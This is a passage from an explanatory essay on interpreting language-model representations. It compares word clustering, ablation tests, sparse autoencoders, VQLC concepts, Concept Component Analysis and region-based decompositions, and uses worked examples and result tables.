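|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41–44% | 41–45% | 42–65% | 7–11% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 42–43% | 30–34% | 39–69% | 7–10% |
| ALBERT | 69–77% | 70–74% | 65–92% | 0% |

The models rely on single words, and the clusters are a convenient way to find them. But the experiment tests the words rather than the clusters. Putting a word like "awful" in front of a favourable review might change the prediction just as often if the word came from a dictionary of negative terms. Comparing the cluster words with words from such a dictionary, or from neutral clusters, would show whether the clusters add anything.

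Ablation changes the vector directly, so with a suitable control it can show that the model's output depends on something in the removed direction. For the last layer, the existing experiments haven't ruled out that ablation removes the predicted class and nothing more specific.

Even a well-controlled ablation by orthogonal projection tests only the direction of a cluster's mean. Two clusterings that divide the words quite differently give the same result if the relevant means point the same way, so we can't use ablation to determine which boundaries are right.

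A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model predicts "positive" whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and a review has the vector (2, 2). Setting either number to zero leaves a sum of 2, so the prediction stays the same, but setting both to zero changes it. The model uses both numbers, but removing them one at a time would suggest that it uses neither.

### Two properties, four clusters

Yu and colleagues describe each cluster as representing "a unique facet" of its words. This works best if a word shows one facet at a time. Many researchers now think of a vector as a sum instead:

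$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Each $f_j$ is a direction that stands for one feature, such as past tense, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any word. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. It can do so because only a few features are active at once, so they rarely interfere.

An invented example shows why this matters for clustering. Let past tense add 3 to the first number of a verb's vector, and let negative sentiment add 2 to the second. The two properties are independent, so there are four kinds of verbs:

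| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Present | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Past | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |

A clustering needs $K=4$ to describe these verbs fully, while two features are enough. At $K=2$, Ward's method separates present from past, because that difference is larger, and the clusters no longer show sentiment. The gap between the number of clusters and features needed grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten independent yes-or-no properties need ten features but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ clusters, about as many as Dalvi and colleagues used for a whole layer.

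Clusters do better when categories exclude one another, as months do. Similarly, most of the possible combinations of ten properties may never occur in real text. In such cases, clusters can give a shorter description and show which combinations are common.

### How sparse autoencoders separate features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the vectors alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild $x$:

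$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets many of the numbers to zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, rewards using few features weakly. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values. Unlike a cluster number, $z$ can mark one occurrence as past tense, negative and about money at the same time.

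The method still requires the researcher to choose a number like $K$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the researcher sets the length of $z$ without knowing the true number of features. The survey calls the entries of $z$ "latents" rather than features because they may not correspond to the model's features.

With too many latents, a sparse autoencoder can become something like a clustering. In the example with two properties, a past-tense negative verb has the vector (3, 2). If each latent's direction has length 1, separate latents for past tense and negativity add $3 + 2 = 5$ to the second term of the loss. A single latent pointing along (3, 2) adds only $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ and reconstructs the vector just as well. Training therefore favours a latent for the combination if there is room for an extra one.

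*SplInterp* (2025) treats k-means as an autoencoder that replaces each vector with a fixed centroid, and sparse autoencoders as a generalization of k-means in which the reconstruction can vary within each region. The two methods are therefore more closely related than the contrast between groups and features suggests.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the right features?

Nobody knows the true features of real vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

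When all features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each vector, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. Rare facets are therefore a problem for sparse autoencoders as well as for Ward's method.

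They also trained autoencoders on vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three versions in which part of the autoencoder was random. The first version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder's. The third let the decoder's directions move, but only if their cosine similarity to their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above.

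| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test intervenes in the model, so even success there doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own features. However, the version with movable directions isn't fully random. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02, so training can move a vector much closer to a given direction than chance would.

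Clustering could use a similar control. A researcher would pick 1,000 occurrences at random as fixed centres and assign every other occurrence to the nearest one. If these clusters matched nearly as many linguistic categories as those from Ward's method, the matches would reflect the general layout of the space and depend little on the exact cluster boundaries.

### Clusters and sparse autoencoders on the same task

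*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* compares its codebook method, VQLC, with ready-made sparse autoencoders for Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. For the main comparison, the researchers turned the autoencoder into a clustering by treating all tokens with the same strongest latent as one concept. They averaged the vectors of those tokens, then removed the concept's direction from the vector that determines the prediction.

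On news topics, removing a VQLC concept changed Qwen's confidence by 0.444, compared with 0.338 for an autoencoder concept. VQLC had 399 concepts and the autoencoder had 1,834. On film reviews and toxicity, VQLC's lead was much larger.

Keeping only each token's strongest latent puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because the method is designed to represent a token with several latents at once. For example, the last token of a news story might activate a latent for "end of the text" at 9, one for business at 6 and one for oil at 5. The token then joins a group of text endings from all kinds of stories, whose average vector contains little about business. Averaging also replaces the direction the autoencoder learned with a mixture of everything the group's tokens have in common.

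Using each token's five strongest latents as a group doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every combination is a separate concept. On the news data, this gave 176,251 concepts, and the change in confidence fell to 0.167.

In an appendix, the researchers report a fairer test in which they set the strongest latents to zero and rebuild the vector from the rest. The table shows the average change in confidence.

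| Model | Data | VQLC concept | Tokens grouped by strongest latent | Five strongest latents set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | News topics | **0.444** | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| | Toxicity | 0.304 | 0.093 | **0.327** |
| | Film reviews | **0.296** | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Gemma | News topics | 0.180 | 0.021 | **0.229** |
| | Toxicity | **0.130** | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| | Film reviews | **0.029** | 0.000 | 0.013 |

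With this test, the autoencoder does better in two of six settings. For Qwen on news, setting only the strongest latent to zero changed confidence by 0.030, while setting five to zero changed it by 0.207. The strongest latent therefore often isn't the one that matters for the task.

Some of the autoencoder's effect may come from imperfect reconstruction, which changes the vector even if no latent is removed. VQLC has an advantage because it learned its concepts from each task's training text, while the autoencoders learned from general text. The researchers call the comparison complementary and don't treat the autoencoders as a baseline, which seems right because the units are so different.

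### Vectors as mixtures of log-probabilities

The idea that vectors are sums of features began as a hypothesis. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a version of it from the way language models learn. They assume that hidden concepts $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$, such as tense, topic or sentiment, generate both a text $x$ and its next token $y$. A model predicts the next token from the product of two vectors, $f(x)$ for the text and $g(y)$ for the token:

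$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

They prove that under three conditions

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\; \dots;\; \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b.$$

The bracket contains the log probability, given the text, of each possible value of every concept. The matrix $A$ mixes these numbers into the model's dimensions, and $b$ is a constant.

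The theorem assumes that the token vectors $g(y)$ vary in enough directions, that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, and that changing a single token hardly changes which concepts are likely. The second condition matters most for facets. When a generative model has read only "The bank", the text doesn't yet show which kind of bank is meant, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. The theorem applies to the vector from which a model predicts the next token, not to the middle layers or to BERT's vectors for visible words, where most of the clustering has been done.

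Where the theorem holds, every concept contributes to a vector's position. Two texts have nearby vectors if the model's probabilities are similar for all the concepts that $A$ weights heavily. A cluster then corresponds to a combination of concept values, as in the example with tense and sentiment.

The logarithm adds a further complication. Take one concept with the values "past" and "present", and let $A$ pass on the two log-probabilities unchanged. The model is 99% sure that text 1 is in the past tense, 99.9999% sure that text 2 is, and 99% sure that text 3 is in the present tense. Their vectors are about

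- text 1: (−0.01, −4.61)
- text 2: (0, −13.82)
- text 3: (−4.61, −0.01)

Texts 1 and 2 are 9.2 apart, but texts 1 and 3 are only 6.5 apart. Ward's method would therefore group a past-tense text with a present-tense one before it grouped the two past-tense texts. Clusters of such vectors can divide texts by how certain the model is, even when the texts share a category. Converting the mixture back into probabilities would remove this effect, but that requires undoing $A$ first.

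Undoing $A$ has no unique solution without further assumptions, because many different mixtures produce the same vectors. Liu and colleagues assume that only a few concept values are likely for any text, and train an autoencoder that applies this assumption to probabilities instead of raw activations. On 27 contrasts between texts that differ in one concept, its outputs correlated with a supervised classifier's estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The theorem determined what the classifier should estimate, so the test somewhat favours their method. When they used the outputs to train classifiers on 113 other datasets with few examples, the advantage was not statistically significant.

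### Regions with their own directions

Clusters and features can also be combined. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a model's vector space into regions, as a clustering does, and then finds a few directions of variation within each region. A vector in region $k$ is approximately

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions and $z$ gives the vector's position along them. One region might contain verbs of motion, with one direction for tense and another for speed. Coenen and colleagues' plot of "die" looked much like this, with gradual variation inside one of its clusters.

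*SplInterp* gives a theoretical reason to expect good reconstructions from such a model. Among all autoencoders that apply a separate linear rule in each region, the most accurate combines a k-means-like division with principal component analysis inside each region. Sparse autoencoders trade some of this accuracy for features that keep the same meaning everywhere. In a model with regions, "past tense" may have a different direction for verbs of motion than for verbs of speech, so researchers must compare the directions afterwards to learn whether the network treats them as one property.
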